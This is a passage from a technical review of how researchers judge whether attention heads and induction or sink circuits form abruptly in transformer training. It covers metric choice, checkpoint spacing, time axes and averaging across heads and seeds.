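Aoyama and colleagues plotted four of these metrics for a 125-million-parameter model: the best prefix-matching score of any head, the best logit attribution of any head, and the whole model's accuracy and mean rank. All four changed abruptly at about the same time, though accuracy changed slightly later.

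The mean rank is the most informative of the four. If the right token's score had risen steadily, the mean rank would have fallen fastest at the start of training. Instead, it dropped abruptly when the head metrics rose, which suggests that the score itself began to rise faster. This is evidence against the simplest version of the mirage argument for induction heads, which attributes the suddenness entirely to how outputs are scored. But the softmax inside the head could still have turned a gradual improvement in matching into a fast improvement in output.

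Accuracy lags, as expected from the table. Aoyama and colleagues interpret this lag as a sign that a latent ability forms before a visible one. They may be right, but accuracy would also lag if there were only one ability and it improved steadily.

Whether accuracy rises only "slightly later" than prefix matching also depends on what the gap is compared with. The researchers fitted a separate equation for the emergence point under each metric. For the plotted model's batch and context size, these equations put the start of the rise at about 21 million tokens for prefix matching and 99 million for accuracy. This gap is small in a run of a billion tokens, but it means accuracy took more than four times as long to start rising. For the much larger batches and contexts used to train the Pythia models, the same equations give a gap of only about 10%.

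Accuracy can hide an abrupt change. Judged by accuracy, one model trained with a batch size of 512 seemed to have failed to learn copying, but its mean rank improved abruptly. Metrics for attention heads can also give conflicting results. When Aoyama and colleagues trained models on artificial text with many repetitions but no other dependence between neighbouring tokens, prefix matching stayed low while logit attribution was high. They suggest that these heads may copy by another mechanism, so a flat prefix-matching curve doesn't prove that no copying head has formed.

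### When several metrics change together

Metrics that turn at the same moment are not necessarily separate confirmations of a phase transition, but Hong and Hong (2025) explicitly argue that they are in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*. They trained a 3.6-million-parameter transformer to predict Shakespeare one character at a time and generated text from it at each checkpoint. They labelled a generated word correct if it occurs in the training text.

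Around steps 230–250 of 600, several measures changed together across five training runs. The average length of correct words rose quickly from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters, and the variety of incorrect words peaked and then fell sharply. There were also shifts in how evenly both kinds of words were spread through the text. The loss did not change unusually. Hong and Hong conclude that the change cannot be a measurement artifact because it appears in several independent, continuous metrics.

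However, these metrics are not independent, because they all come from the same text and labels, and some are linked by arithmetic. Hong and Hong divided the text into 21-word windows and counted the correct and incorrect words in each. For each type of word, they computed a dispersion D, the variance of the counts divided by their mean. D is 1 for rare, random events and lower for events that are more evenly spread. They report a "dispersion flip", in which D for correct words fell from near 1 and D for incorrect words rose towards 1.

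The counts of correct and incorrect words in each window must add up to 21. If each word is correct with probability p, independently of the others, D equals 1 − p for correct words and p for incorrect words. A rising share of correct words is therefore enough to produce the flip, even if the model doesn't reorganize how it uses them. It is also enough to produce the overall trends in the paper's other statistic, which measures how far the counts depart from a Poisson distribution. It doesn't explain why D briefly returns towards 1 around the transition, but a temporary fall in the share of correct words could.

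The metrics also involve thresholds. One wrong character usually makes a word incorrect, so labeling words this way is close to scoring by exact match. The mirage argument predicts this combination of a smooth loss and a sharp change in word-level scores. Hong and Hong did not measure attention heads, and they leave open how their statistics relate to changes inside the network.

Two metrics provide separate evidence to the extent that one could change without the other. By this standard, the four metrics used by Aoyama and colleagues are closer to two, because prefix matching and logit attribution both depend on where a head attends, and accuracy and mean rank both come from the same output probabilities. Prefix matching and the loss have less in common, so their agreement in the 2022 study is stronger evidence that something real changed. It doesn't show that the change was sudden. If one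 gradual process drives both metrics, they will change at the same time, and each may look steep for its own reasons.

### Replies to the mirage argument

For attention heads, the most direct evidence against the idea that the choice of metric creates the apparent suddenness is the bump in the training loss. The loss is a continuous metric that training minimizes, and nobody chose it to make the change look steep.

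*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) plots test scores against training loss instead of model size. The scores came from successive checkpoints of models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, and the points from all three models fell on the same curves. On eight of twelve test sets, scores improved from the beginning as the loss fell. On the other four, which contain exam questions and mathematical word problems in English and Chinese, scores stayed at chance until the loss reached about 2.2 and then climbed.

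To check whether the scoring had caused the apparent threshold, Du and colleagues rescored the two sets of exam questions with continuous measures. The probability the models gave the right option also began to improve only at the threshold. The Brier score, which adds up the squared errors of the predicted probabilities (so lower is better), improved earlier, as one would expect from the mirage argument. But Du and colleagues show that this improvement needn't reflect any knowledge of the answers. On questions with four options, a model can ignore the question and average 1.5 by always giving option A a probability of one, or 0.75 by always giving each option 25%. Only scores below 0.75 show ability, and the models reached those only after the threshold.

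This is a strong objection to assuming that a continuous metric must be better. The softmax also cannot easily explain the flat stretch. With four options, a steadily rising score would raise the probability of the right answer almost immediately, starting at 75% of the maximum slope, compared with only 4% for the 100 positions in the earlier example.

The reply has limits, though. Du and colleagues scored the mathematical problems only by exact match, so the p^L explanation remains possible there. Past the threshold, the scores climb gradually, so the curves have something like a corner rather than a jump. This is evidence for a threshold but not for a sudden change. The curves also describe test scores, and a threshold in a test score may or may not correspond to a change in particular heads.

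In *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, Havlík (2025) argues on philosophical grounds that disputes over metrics and loss thresholds miss what emergence is, which is a network having abilities as a whole that do not reduce to the behaviour of its individual neurons. Even if this is correct, it doesn't help decide whether a change is abrupt, because an ability could be emergent in this sense and still develop slowly.

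### Whether any metric is privileged

Rescaling the vertical axis can straighten any smoothly rising curve, as converting attention to log-odds does, or make it as steep as a researcher likes. A curve's shape is therefore evidence of abruptness only if there is a reason to prefer that scale.

The choice of metric depends on the purpose. Loss is the natural scale for studying how training proceeds, because training minimizes it. Attention weights are natural for studying what a head passes on to later layers. Exact match can be right for users, since a phone number with one wrong digit is useless, and Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the best metric arguably depends on human preferences. For early warning, the log-odds of attention and the mean rank are better than accuracy because they can change while accuracy is still zero. Researchers who already know the mechanism can also build a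 metric from it.

The bump in the loss curve also depends on the scale. It stands out because the curve is not convex there, and rescaling can make a falling curve convex. The reasons to take the bump seriously are that loss is a natural scale and that one-layer models show no bump on the same scale.

A smooth rescaling that can be smoothly reversed neither creates nor removes jumps and corners in a curve. Testing for a phase transition in the strict sense therefore doesn't require a particular metric, as long as the metric itself has no cutoff. In the theoretical model of Catteau and colleagues, for instance, the training and test errors are singular at the same amount of data at which the heads begin to align with the feature, so either the errors or the alignment would reveal the transition.

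The choice of metric still matters for real language models because they are finite. In BERT, an older language model that fills in missing words, Catteau and colleagues measure specialization by taking the best head for each grammatical relation and checking how accurately it picks out the related word. This is a sensible measure of what the heads do, but like copying accuracy, it can rise steeply while the underlying attention scores change gradually.

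## Checkpoint spacing and the time axis

The choice of metric changes the height of a training curve at each moment. The curve's horizontal shape depends on when researchers save the model and how they plot time, and either choice can make a slow change look like a jump.

### What a jump between two checkpoints shows

Suppose a head's prefix-matching score is 0.05 at one checkpoint and 0.90 at the next. The rise may have taken the whole interval or a single training step, so the interval gives an upper bound on its duration but no lower bound. A lower bound requires at least two checkpoints where the score is partway up. If the score is 0.3 at one checkpoint and 0.6 at a later one, the full rise took longer than the time between them, assuming the score only went up.

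The bound is most useful relative to the training that came before. If t₁ is the last checkpoint with a low score and t₂ the first with a high one, then

duration of the rise / training before it ≤ (t₂ − t₁) / t₁.

When each checkpoint comes at twice the step number of the previous one, the right-hand side is 1. A jump between neighbouring checkpoints could then reflect a gradual change that took as long as all the training before it. To show that a change took less than a tenth of the preceding training, a researcher needs checkpoints no more than 10% apart. The shift that Hong and Hong report around steps 230–250 would be that fast if it was complete within those 20 steps, which are about 9% of the training before them.

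Adding checkpoints shrinks the bound until it reaches the actual duration of the rise. The bound can't shrink below one training step, because the network has no intermediate weights between updates. So no sampling scheme can prove that a change during training is discontinuous.

### The two schedules in the induction-head study

Olsson and colleagues trained their small models for 10,000 steps, or about 10 billion tokens, and saved them every 50 steps. This gave 200 checkpoints, roughly 50 million tokens apart. About 50 of them fall in the window from 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, and about 40 in the small models' own window of 1 to 3 billion. At 1 billion tokens, the next checkpoint comes after 5% more tokens, so the checkpoints are close enough together to measure how long the rise took in each model.

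The large models had 14 or 15 checkpoints each, at steps that doubled from 32 to 131,072, plus one or two at the end. Step 2,048 came at 2.15 billion tokens. Where the batch size stayed the same, the next two checkpoints came at 4.3 and 8.6 billion, so only one falls inside the window. In the two largest models, the number of tokens per step increased after step 2,048, so the next checkpoint came later and may have missed the window.

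The paper acknowledges that the sparse checkpoints make it harder to judge the shape of the curves for the large models. The evidence that the change is abrupt therefore comes mainly from models with two to six layers. For models of up to 13 billion parameters, the data show roughly when induction heads formed, but not how quickly.

### Sharp and gradual attention sinks

Sparse checkpoints also affect a more recent claim about attention sinks, which are heads that attend mostly to the first token regardless of the text. A common explanation is that attention weights must add up to one, so a head with nothing to contribute must still put its weight somewhere harmless.

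In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu counted attention sinks at up to ten checkpoints each in Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters for each token. Xu counted a head as a sink if it favoured the first token over the other targets tested and its selectivity for that token was at least 30.

In OLMo, the share of heads that were sinks rose from 7.4% at 117 billion tokens to 70.3% at 264 billion, the next checkpoint in the study. Xu calls this a sharp phase transition. In OLMoE, which was trained on the same dataset, the share rose from 3.5% at 20 billion tokens to 42.2% at 104 billion. Xu calls this rise and Pythia's gradual ramps.

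| Model | Interval (billion tokens) | Points per doubling of tokens | Points per billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo ("sharp") | 117–264 | 54 | 0.43 |
| OLMoE ("gradual") | 20–104 | 16 | 0.46 |
| Pythia ("gradual") | 6–21 | 11 | 1.28 |

OLMo's rise is about three times as fast as OLMoE's per doubling of tokens, but the two are about equal per billion tokens. Pythia's rise is the fastest of all per billion tokens, based on Xu's layer-by-layer counts, which add up to 38 of 128 heads at 21 billion tokens. OLMo's rise came much later in training, when a doubling meant more than 100 billion tokens.

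Average rates over such different intervals are a rough guide. It is more informative to ask how long each model took to get from one level to another. Xu found that heads that became sinks stayed sinks, so the share only rises, and the checkpoints on either side of a level limit when the model crossed it. For the rise from 10% to 50% of heads, they give these ranges:

| Model | Duration (billion tokens) | Tokens at 50% divided by tokens at 10% |
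|---|---|---|
| OLMo | at most 147 | at most 2.3 |
| OLMoE | 63 to 399 | 2.5 to 21 |
| Pythia | 73 to 299 | 13 to 280 |

Measured as a ratio, OLMo's rise was the fastest whatever happened between checkpoints, though this holds only narrowly against OLMoE. Measured in tokens, the ranges overlap, so the order is unknown. The difference is clearer higher up the curve, where OLMo went from 10% to 70% in at most 147 billion tokens and OLMoE took at least 797 billion. Xu is therefore right that OLMo's sinks formed faster overall.

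That still doesn't make the rise a phase transition. A logistic curve fitted through OLMo's two checkpoints, levelling off at the final 80.9%, reaches half its height at about 197 billion tokens. It rises from 10% to 90% of its height over 154 billion tokens, which is 0.78 times the number needed to reach half height, compared with 0.67 for the induction-head window. The smooth curve is also close to the earlier data, predicting about three sinks among OLMo's 256 heads at 52 billion tokens, where Xu counted none.

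Xu acknowledges that the underlying change could be sharper or smoother than the checkpoint grid suggests. Xu also studied only one training run per model and cautions that the results describe those particular runs. Another run of either model might have produced a different shape, which limits the paper's conclusion that the mixture-of-experts design smooths the transition.

Narrowing the gap may not require new training. According to Aoyama and colleagues, OLMo's developers provide a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. That schedule would give 69 more checkpoints between steps 56,000 and 126,000, where Xu's jump occurs.

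### Linear and logarithmic time

The slope of a curve on a logarithmic time axis is

dy/d(ln t) = t · dy/dt,

so the same rise looks steeper the later it happens. A rise that takes 2 billion tokens spans 1.6 doublings if it starts at 1 billion tokens, but only 0.03 doublings if it starts at 100 billion.

A logarithmic axis can also make a delay appear where there was none. Suppose a score follows 1 − e^(−t/τ), where τ sets the timescale. The score rises fastest at the start of training and slows from then on. On a logarithmic axis from 0.001τ to 10τ, however, it looks nearly flat for the first half and then climbs in an S-curve.

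OLMo's jump is too steep for this explanation. Between 117 and 264 billion tokens, a curve of this kind can rise by at most 29% of its final height, whatever the value of τ. OLMo's share of sinks rose by 78% of its final height, so there really was a delay before most of them formed.

Linear axes have the opposite problem, because they compress early changes. On a plot of OLMo's full 3-trillion-token run, a rise that took 2.5 billion tokens would occupy less than a thousandth of the width and look like a vertical line.

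The right axis depends on the question. The absolute number of tokens or steps matters when deciding how often to test a model during training. A logarithmic axis is more useful for judging whether a change was short compared with the training before it, because it shows ratios directly. Hoogland and colleagues also locate the boundaries of their developmental stages in logarithmic time, so those boundaries need the same care.

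Even the bump in the loss curve depends on the axis, since a curve can be convex in t without being convex in ln t. But some observations hold on either axis. For example, Olsson and colleagues found that the loss falls more slowly in small models than in large ones before the phase change, and that the order reverses afterwards. They measured the slopes against the logarithm of tokens. Converting to ordinary tokens divides each model's slope by the number of tokens seen so far, which is the same for both models at a given point in training, so the reversal remains.

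Researchers also have to choose whether to measure training in updates or tokens. For a context of 1,024 tokens, the equation from Aoyama and colleagues predicts that induction heads start to form after about 2,800 updates with a batch size of 16 and 780 updates with a batch size of 512. In tokens, the order reverses, with heads starting to form after about 46 million for the small batch and 407 million for the large one. Aoyama and colleagues saw the same reversal when they replotted their curves.

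Within one run, the choice between steps and tokens doesn't affect how abrupt a change looks as long as the batch size is fixed, because the two are then proportional. In Anthropic's two largest models, tokens per step increased at some point after 2.15 billion tokens. If that happened before or during the rise of the induction heads, the rise would look shorter relative to the time before it when plotted by step than by token.

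### Transitions before the first checkpoint

The first OLMoE checkpoint available to Xu was at 20 billion tokens. By then, at least five heads had passed Xu's threshold for induction heads, so the data can't show how quickly they formed.

OLMo has a similar problem. Aoyama and colleagues did not use it because its first checkpoint comes after 4 billion tokens of training, which is probably after the transition. Their equation supports this, predicting that the rise starts at about 1.3 billion tokens for batches of 2,048 sequences of 2,048 tokens, a batch size consistent with the checkpoint's token count.

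Xu used an OLMo version whose first checkpoint is at 2 billion tokens, and the results are ambiguous. Xu writes that induction appears at about 10 billion tokens, but a table of how early the final induction heads can be identified lists one of the three at 2 billion.

Pythia's developers released checkpoints from the start of training, but Xu's date for the formation of induction heads still depended on which checkpoints Xu chose. Xu dates it to about 6 billion tokens because the head that ends up as the strongest induction head has a selectivity of 3.9 at 1.1 billion tokens and 172 at 6.3 billion, the next checkpoint in the main analysis. But a separate check of the threshold used the checkpoint at step 1,000 (2.1 billion tokens), where the strongest head already had a selectivity of 125. Another signal in the head that ends up strongest had already changed by 0.5 billion tokens.

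The rise starts at about 0.8 billion tokens, according to the equation that Aoyama and colleagues fitted partly to Pythia models. Pythia's released checkpoints go from step 256 to step 512 to step 1,000, so only one falls between 0.5 and 2.1 billion tokens. Measuring the rise more finely would require training the model again.

Gaps between checkpoints obscure the speed of events more than their order. Xu concludes that in OLMo and OLMoE, attention sinks form 10–20 times later in training than induction heads. In OLMo, the third induction head passed the threshold between 10 and 23 billion tokens, and half of all heads had become sinks between 117 and 264 billion. The factor could therefore be from 5 to 26, but the order is clear. Sparse checkpoints could also miss a head that performs induction only temporarily, as some of Xu's heads did.

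### Tests of checkpoint density

A direct way to test the effect of spacing is to save checkpoints often during a run, discard some of them and repeat the analysis. Honarvar (2026) did this in *Mode Dynamics* for five runs of a one-layer transformer on a small induction task.

Honarvar saved the weights every 100 steps for 100,000 steps and split the changes between checkpoints into "modes", directions in which many weights move together. Honarvar then compared the five modes that affected the output most with those found using only every second, fifth or tenth checkpoint. The last column of this table gives the average number of modes needed to account for 90% of the effects on the output, by Honarvar's measure.

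| Spacing (steps) | Overlap with modes at 100-step spacing | Modes needed for 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 3.0 |
| 200 | 0.850 | 2.2 |
| 500 | 0.743 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.527 | 2.0 |

An overlap of 1 means that the two sets of modes span the same directions, and 0 means that they have none in common. Two random sets of five directions in this network, which has about 13,000 weights, would overlap by about 0.0004. The modes found at 1,000-step spacing therefore overlap with those found with dense checkpoints far more than chance would predict, but the two sets still differ substantially. The finding that a few modes account for most of the effect depends much less on checkpoint spacing.

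The number of modes needed was less stable in a real language model, rising from 13 to 21 when Honarvar went from 51 to 101 checkpoints of Pythia-70M, so Honarvar does not claim that the count has converged. These results are only indirect evidence about attention heads, because they concern changes in the weights and because a one-layer network cannot contain the usual two-head induction circuit.

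In *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, Billa (2026) trained transformers of six sizes on tasks such as sorting and addition, and tracked how many dimensions their internal vectors effectively used. This number dipped early in training. On hard tasks, it reached its lowest point before the model reached 50% accuracy. Coarser checkpoints shifted the estimated low point by a few hundred steps but didn't change this order.

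That robustness makes sense because the dip falls within the first 1,000 steps, while at medium difficulty the models took 2,600 to 6,900 steps to learn the hard tasks. But they learned many of the easy tasks within 1,000 steps, so an error of a few hundred steps could reverse the order for those tasks. Checkpoint spacing was also not the only difference between the models, because Billa compared models of different sizes, measured at between 76 and 206 checkpoints, instead of removing checkpoints from a single run.

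Billa counts a task as learned only if accuracy is at least 50% at three checkpoints in a row, so the definition depends on checkpoint spacing. Three checkpoints span 200 steps early in training but 4,000 after step 50,000, so an ability that appears later has to last much longer to count. Setting a minimum duration in steps would avoid this.

### A sufficient sampling plan

The first decision is how abrupt a change the study should be able to detect. If each checkpoint's step count is 5% higher than the last, the checkpoints can show that a change took less than 5% of the training before it. Covering steps 100 to 10,000 at that spacing takes about 95 checkpoints, fewer than half of the 200 that Olsson and colleagues saved for each small model. Their checkpoints are evenly spaced, which is too coarse at step 100, where neighbouring checkpoints are 50% apart, and finer than necessary at step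 10,000, where they are 0.5% apart.

Aoyama and colleagues saved 30 checkpoints per run, mostly at every million tokens up to 10 million, then at 20 million, 30 million, and so on. The token count doubles between the checkpoints at 10 and 20 million but grows by only 11% between those at 90 and 100 million, so the same curve could look like a jump or a slope depending on when it rises.

Storage limits how many checkpoints researchers can save. In Honarvar's study, 101 checkpoints of a 70-million-parameter model took up 28.5 gigabytes. The same number of checkpoints of a 13-billion-parameter model would take up more than 5 terabytes at the same precision. But researchers can track a known metric without saving the weights, by computing every head's prefix-matching score during training and storing only the scores.

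*Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) describes a way to examine a model at selected training steps by training it twice. In the first run, experimenters save no checkpoints, but every 100 steps they record the loss, accuracy and size of the weights, along with a hash (a digital fingerprint) of the model. They then select which steps to save, using a rule fixed in advance. Finally, they retrain from the same random seed, save the model only at those steps, and abort the run if a hash doesn't match the one from the first run.

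The rule doesn't use the outcome being studied, so the researchers can't pick the checkpoints with the most dramatic results. It also uses only the first time a run crosses a threshold, because some runs fall back below 95% accuracy long after they have learned the task. Otherwise, late checkpoints from those runs would count as early ones.

The first run would record attention-head scores at closely spaced steps, and the second would save checkpoints around the rise in those scores. If a model is too expensive to train twice, developers can repeat only the stretch between two existing checkpoints, provided they kept the optimizer state and data order. For OLMo's attention sinks, that stretch is 147 billion tokens, or less than 5% of the run.

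The researcher should then discard every second checkpoint and re-estimate the duration of the rise. If the estimate grows in proportion to the spacing, the checkpoints were too sparse to measure the duration. If the estimate barely changes and several checkpoints lie within the rise, the researcher can report upper and lower bounds on the duration.

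## Averaging over heads, tokens and training runs

Most published training curves are summaries. A loss curve averages over tokens, a count of induction heads combines many heads, and a line with an error band averages over runs. Even with a checkpoint at every step, a summary can look gradual when everything in it changed abruptly, and the reverse can also happen with some summaries.

### Ten heads

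Suppose ten heads each rise linearly from 0 to 1 on some score over 100 steps. The first starts at step 0, the second at step 100, and so on until the last starts at step 900.

| Summary | Shape | Time from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Any single head | Steep ramp | 80 steps |
| Best head | Steep ramp, then flat | 80 steps |
| Mean of all ten | Straight line | 800 steps |
| Number of heads above 0.5 | Staircase of ten jumps | 800 steps |

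Averaging over heads makes the change look ten times slower than it is in any single head. The best head's curve shows the right duration, but it is flat from step 100, before the other nine heads have risen.

Now suppose that each head takes 1,000 steps to rise and that the heads start only 5 steps apart. Their mean rises about as slowly as each head does, but the number of heads above 0.5 goes from zero to ten in 45 steps, which is far more abrupt than the change in any single head.

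Adding up the heads' effects on the output can also turn gradual changes in individual heads into a sharp change in the model. Barez and colleagues cite 2024 work by Singh and colleagues in which this happened as many heads gradually became induction-like. For example, suppose ten heads each raise the right token's score steadily from 0 to 2 over 1,000 steps, while the scores of the other 50,256 tokens in the vocabulary stay at zero. Each head's contribution takes 800 steps to go from 10% to 90% of its final value, but the token's probability rises from 10% to 90% in only about 220 steps. The softmax makes the rise sharper, but only because the contributions add up, since one head alone would leave the probability below 0.02%.

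Plain averaging can't cause this second kind of error. If the mean of ten scores rises by 0.8 over some interval, at least one score rises by 0.8 or more. Similarly, an average of convex curves is convex, so averaging over tokens cannot have created the bump in the training loss that Olsson and colleagues reported. Some individual token losses must have had bumps too.

The main studies of induction heads summarize them differently. Olsson and colleagues plotted prefix-matching scores for each head, but averaged loss and the in-context learning score over many texts. Aoyama and colleagues tracked the highest prefix-matching score of any head, so their point of emergence shows when the first head rose but not how long the others took. Xu reported the number and share of heads above a threshold.

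In Xu's work on attention sinks, the share of heads that are sinks rises gradually in Pythia 1B as a whole, partly because it combines layers that changed at different times. In layer 4, the number of sinks among the eight heads rose from zero to seven between 6 and 21 billion training tokens.

### Induction heads that come and go

The number of induction heads can also stay nearly constant while the heads themselves change. In all three of Xu's models, the number reached three to six early in training and then stayed level or fell slightly. To check whether these were the same heads throughout, Xu screened every head again at each checkpoint. The overlap between the first and final sets of induction heads (the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either) was 0.33 in Pythia, 0.33 in OLMo and 0.29 in OLMoE.

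These fractions come from very few heads. They are consistent with two shared heads out of six in Pythia, one out of three in OLMo and two out of seven in OLMoE. OLMo didn't lose any induction heads, so its overlap is low because the circuit was still gaining heads. Xu takes the first set from the earliest checkpoint at which any head passes the threshold, which makes a low overlap more likely.

In the other two models, some heads did replace others. OLMoE's two strongest induction heads at the first checkpoint had selectivities of 165 and 156, which fell to 3 and 1 by the end of training. Another head's selectivity rose from 25 to 165. The overlap in the three models stayed between 0.2 and 0.5 for any threshold between 30 and 100.

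Xu also deleted the heads that dropped out, to check whether they had stopped contributing. In Pythia, deleting them soon after they formed lowered accuracy on a copying test by 10.2 percentage points. By the end of training they had become attention sinks, and deleting them made no noticeable difference. But in OLMoE, one of the two heads that dropped out still contributed. It had switched to attending to the previous occurrence of the current token, which Xu considers part of the induction mechanism, and deleting it lowered accuracy by 3.1 points in a model that got only about 4–5% right.

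Induction heads can seem to form abruptly or gradually, depending on which heads a researcher tracks. Averaging the scores of the finished model's induction heads over training gives a slow rise, because some of them formed late. This average also leaves out heads that were induction heads early in training but later stopped. Tracking the highest score of any head at each point in training avoids both problems, but it can hide one head replacing another because the highest score may stay the same.

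### Sudden gains inside a smooth loss

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes that the loss falls smoothly because it averages over many small, sudden gains. In this account, networks learn skills in discrete chunks, starting with the skills they need most often. If the frequencies with which skills are needed follow a power law, the loss does too.

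For example, suppose the k-th most common skill is needed with frequency proportional to 1/k², and each skill reduces the loss by the same amount whenever it is needed. Learning the first skill removes 61% of the avoidable loss, the tenth removes 0.6%, and the hundredth removes 0.006%. All these gains could be equally sudden, but only the first few would be visible in the average. Induction might be one of the few skills common enough to leave a bump.

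The theory explains how the loss depends on model and data size, but the evidence from language models was tentative. The loss would also be smooth if every skill improved gradually, so a smooth loss can't support the theory by itself, and researchers have to examine the individual values behind the average.

Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, did this by splitting the loss in two ways. They first recorded it separately for each token in a test set. But predicting one token may require several skills, learned at different times, so they also split each token's loss by direction in weight space. A direction b is a particular combination of changes to the model's weights. Between two checkpoints,

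change in a token's loss due to b ≈ (b · gradient of that token's loss) × (b · change in the weights),

plus a small correction for curvature. The first factor measures how sensitive the token's loss is to movement along b, and the second how far the model moved that way. Adding up these changes over training gives one curve for every token and direction. For each direction, a clustering algorithm then groups tokens whose curves have similar shapes.

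Kangaslahti and colleagues chose the directions by stopping at regular points in training and finding the direction in which the loss curved most, excluding those already chosen. They tested the method on a three-layer transformer learning to add three-digit numbers. Clustering the tokens by their whole loss curves largely separated the digit positions (thousands, hundreds, tens and ones), but only splitting the curves by direction isolated the sums that require carrying a 1.

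| Curves used for clustering | Highest share of carries in a cluster | Clusters with a hidden breakthrough |
|---|---|---|
| Whole loss of each token | 51% | 0% |
| Loss split by individual weights | 79% | 1.9% |
| Loss split by random directions | 90% | 3.1% |
| Loss split by high-curvature directions | 97% | 35.5% |

A breakthrough counts as hidden if its average date in the cluster is after step 1,000, when the overall loss had flattened.

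They also trained a three-layer model with 40 million parameters on English Wikipedia. Many of the clusters matched grammatical patterns. One contained "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Another direction separated noun phrases that rename the noun before them from similar phrases in lists. When the loss along it fell for one group, it rose for the other, so averaging over both would hide much of the change.

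Such a flexible method could easily find patterns in noise, so the paper includes several safeguards. The analysis excludes directions along which the average loss did not fall, since these may reflect oscillation instead of learning. For each remaining direction, it also excludes tokens whose loss rose, which removed nearly half of the tokens in the arithmetic task. The clustering algorithm discards outliers and requires at least 150 tokens per cluster (300 for English). The most useful check is the comparison with random directions, because if noise alone produced the hidden breakthroughs, random directions should have produced them about as often.

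This check isn't conclusive. A random direction among nine million weights captures almost none of the model's movement, so it differs from a high-curvature direction in more than noise. Kangaslahti and colleagues report no significance test. They also date breakthroughs with the formula from Chen and colleagues, which marks where a falling loss levels off. A slow decline that began before step 1,000 could therefore count as a hidden breakthrough. A stricter control would run the same procedure on artificial smooth curves and count the breakthroughs it detects.

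The carrying result is also less specific to the method than it first appears, because the 97% is the best cluster from 50 directions, and random directions reached 90%. Splitting the loss by direction clearly helps find carrying, but the choice of direction matters much more for timing than for finding it.

Repeating the analysis across training runs would also guard against noise, because random fluctuations shouldn't recur at the same point. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Chang and colleagues that followed a million tokens through five runs. The loss on some tokens rose or fell suddenly at consistent points across the runs, which is good evidence that a smooth average loss can hide real, abrupt changes. Neither group connects these changes to particular attention heads, so a smooth loss leaves open whether heads change abruptly.

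### Averages over runs

Runs that differ only in their random seed start from different weights and usually see the data in a different order. If the ten heads in the first example were ten runs instead, averaging them would stretch an 80-step rise to 800 steps in the same way. It is better to measure the onset and duration of the rise in each run and report the two separately. Aligning the curves at their steepest points before averaging also removes the stretching, but it can make noisy curves look sharper than they are.

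The spread of scores across runs contains information that the mean loses. At any moment in the example, about one run in ten is partway up, and the others score 0 or 1. The share of runs with intermediate scores shows how long the rise takes compared with the spread of onsets. If half the runs had intermediate scores, the average would reflect a gradual change in each run. Two peaks in the distribution of scores partway through training show that runs pass quickly through the middle. This is a weaker claim than the existence of two stable states, which a formal test for bimodality is meant to detect.

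In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) studied this spread in finished models. They trained 200 small transformers at each of several sizes to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the models fell into two clusters, those that could add the 40-digit numbers and those that mostly couldn't. As size increased, the most common score jumped from low to high, while the average score and the share of successful models rose more smoothly.

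Suppose a capability has a 30% chance of appearing in a model of one size and a 70% chance at the next size up. The average score rises from 0.3 to 0.7, although each model scores close to 0 or 1. A researcher who trains one model per size may see a jump at either size, or none. The gradual average and the abrupt single result are both accurate, but the average measures how often training produces the capability, while the single result shows only whether one run did.

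The two clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact-match accuracy with a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token of the answer, so exact-match scoring alone doesn't explain them. They found the same in a language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, after resetting its last attention layer and output layer with 80 different seeds and retraining it on a mixture of news and multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 10% of the mixture, some models relearned to answer in the required format and others did not. The distribution of their losses on the questions also had more than one peak (a statistical test rejected a single peak, p < 0.001), while the distribution of their ordinary training losses had only one.

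Averages over runs don't always change smoothly. Models that succeeded at addition appeared abruptly when depth went from two layers to three, and no one-layer model succeeded at any width. Zhao and colleagues interpret this as a minimum capacity, which is smaller than the size at which most runs succeed. These results concern model size and data mixture, and they don't show how quickly heads change during a run.

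### Variation in attention heads across seeds

The most direct evidence about heads comes from Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*. They examined ten Pythia runs at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. For simple tasks such as completing a repeated string, they looked for the first checkpoint at which the right token was the most probable. That checkpoint varied widely between seeds, and some of the smaller models never reached it. Larger models reached it earlier on average.

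In individual runs, the probability of the right token stayed very low and then jumped between neighbouring checkpoints, a jump that averaging the ten runs would hide. After the earliest part of training, checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, so a jump at step 50,000 would have taken at most about 2% of the training up to that point.

Baherwani and colleagues then took the attention patterns from the first successful checkpoint and imposed them on the one before. Imposing the patterns of up to 16 heads, selected because they helped most, recovered most of the improvement. The paper shows two heads from the repetition task that changed between the two checkpoints from nearly uniform attention to clear previous-token and copying patterns. This is evidence of abrupt change in the heads themselves, though the selection favours heads whose changes were useful. The other heads may have changed only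 slightly, and their combined effect may have produced much of the jump.

They present the jump in probability as an answer to the mirage argument because probability is continuous. But the softmax can make probability rise more steeply, so the attention patterns are better evidence. The jumps also came at different training steps for different texts within the same run, even though the texts relied on many of the same heads. In the 410-million-parameter models, the overlap between two texts' 16 most important heads averaged 0.23, compared with 0.05 by chance. A jump on one text therefore doesn't necessarily show when the heads used for that text formed.

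This may be why induction heads seem to form at more consistent times than these capabilities do. Aoyama and colleagues repeated six of their training configurations with three seeds each and found that the point of emergence varied little. Their prefix-matching score doesn't depend on whether the model can complete one particular text.

van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, also found consistent timing across ten runs at each of the same five sizes. Performance on several tests began to improve around step 1,000, or 2 billion tokens, which they link to the window in which induction heads form. However, they didn't measure heads. Their test scores also skip from step 1,000 to step 3,000, so they could easily miss differences in timing within that window.

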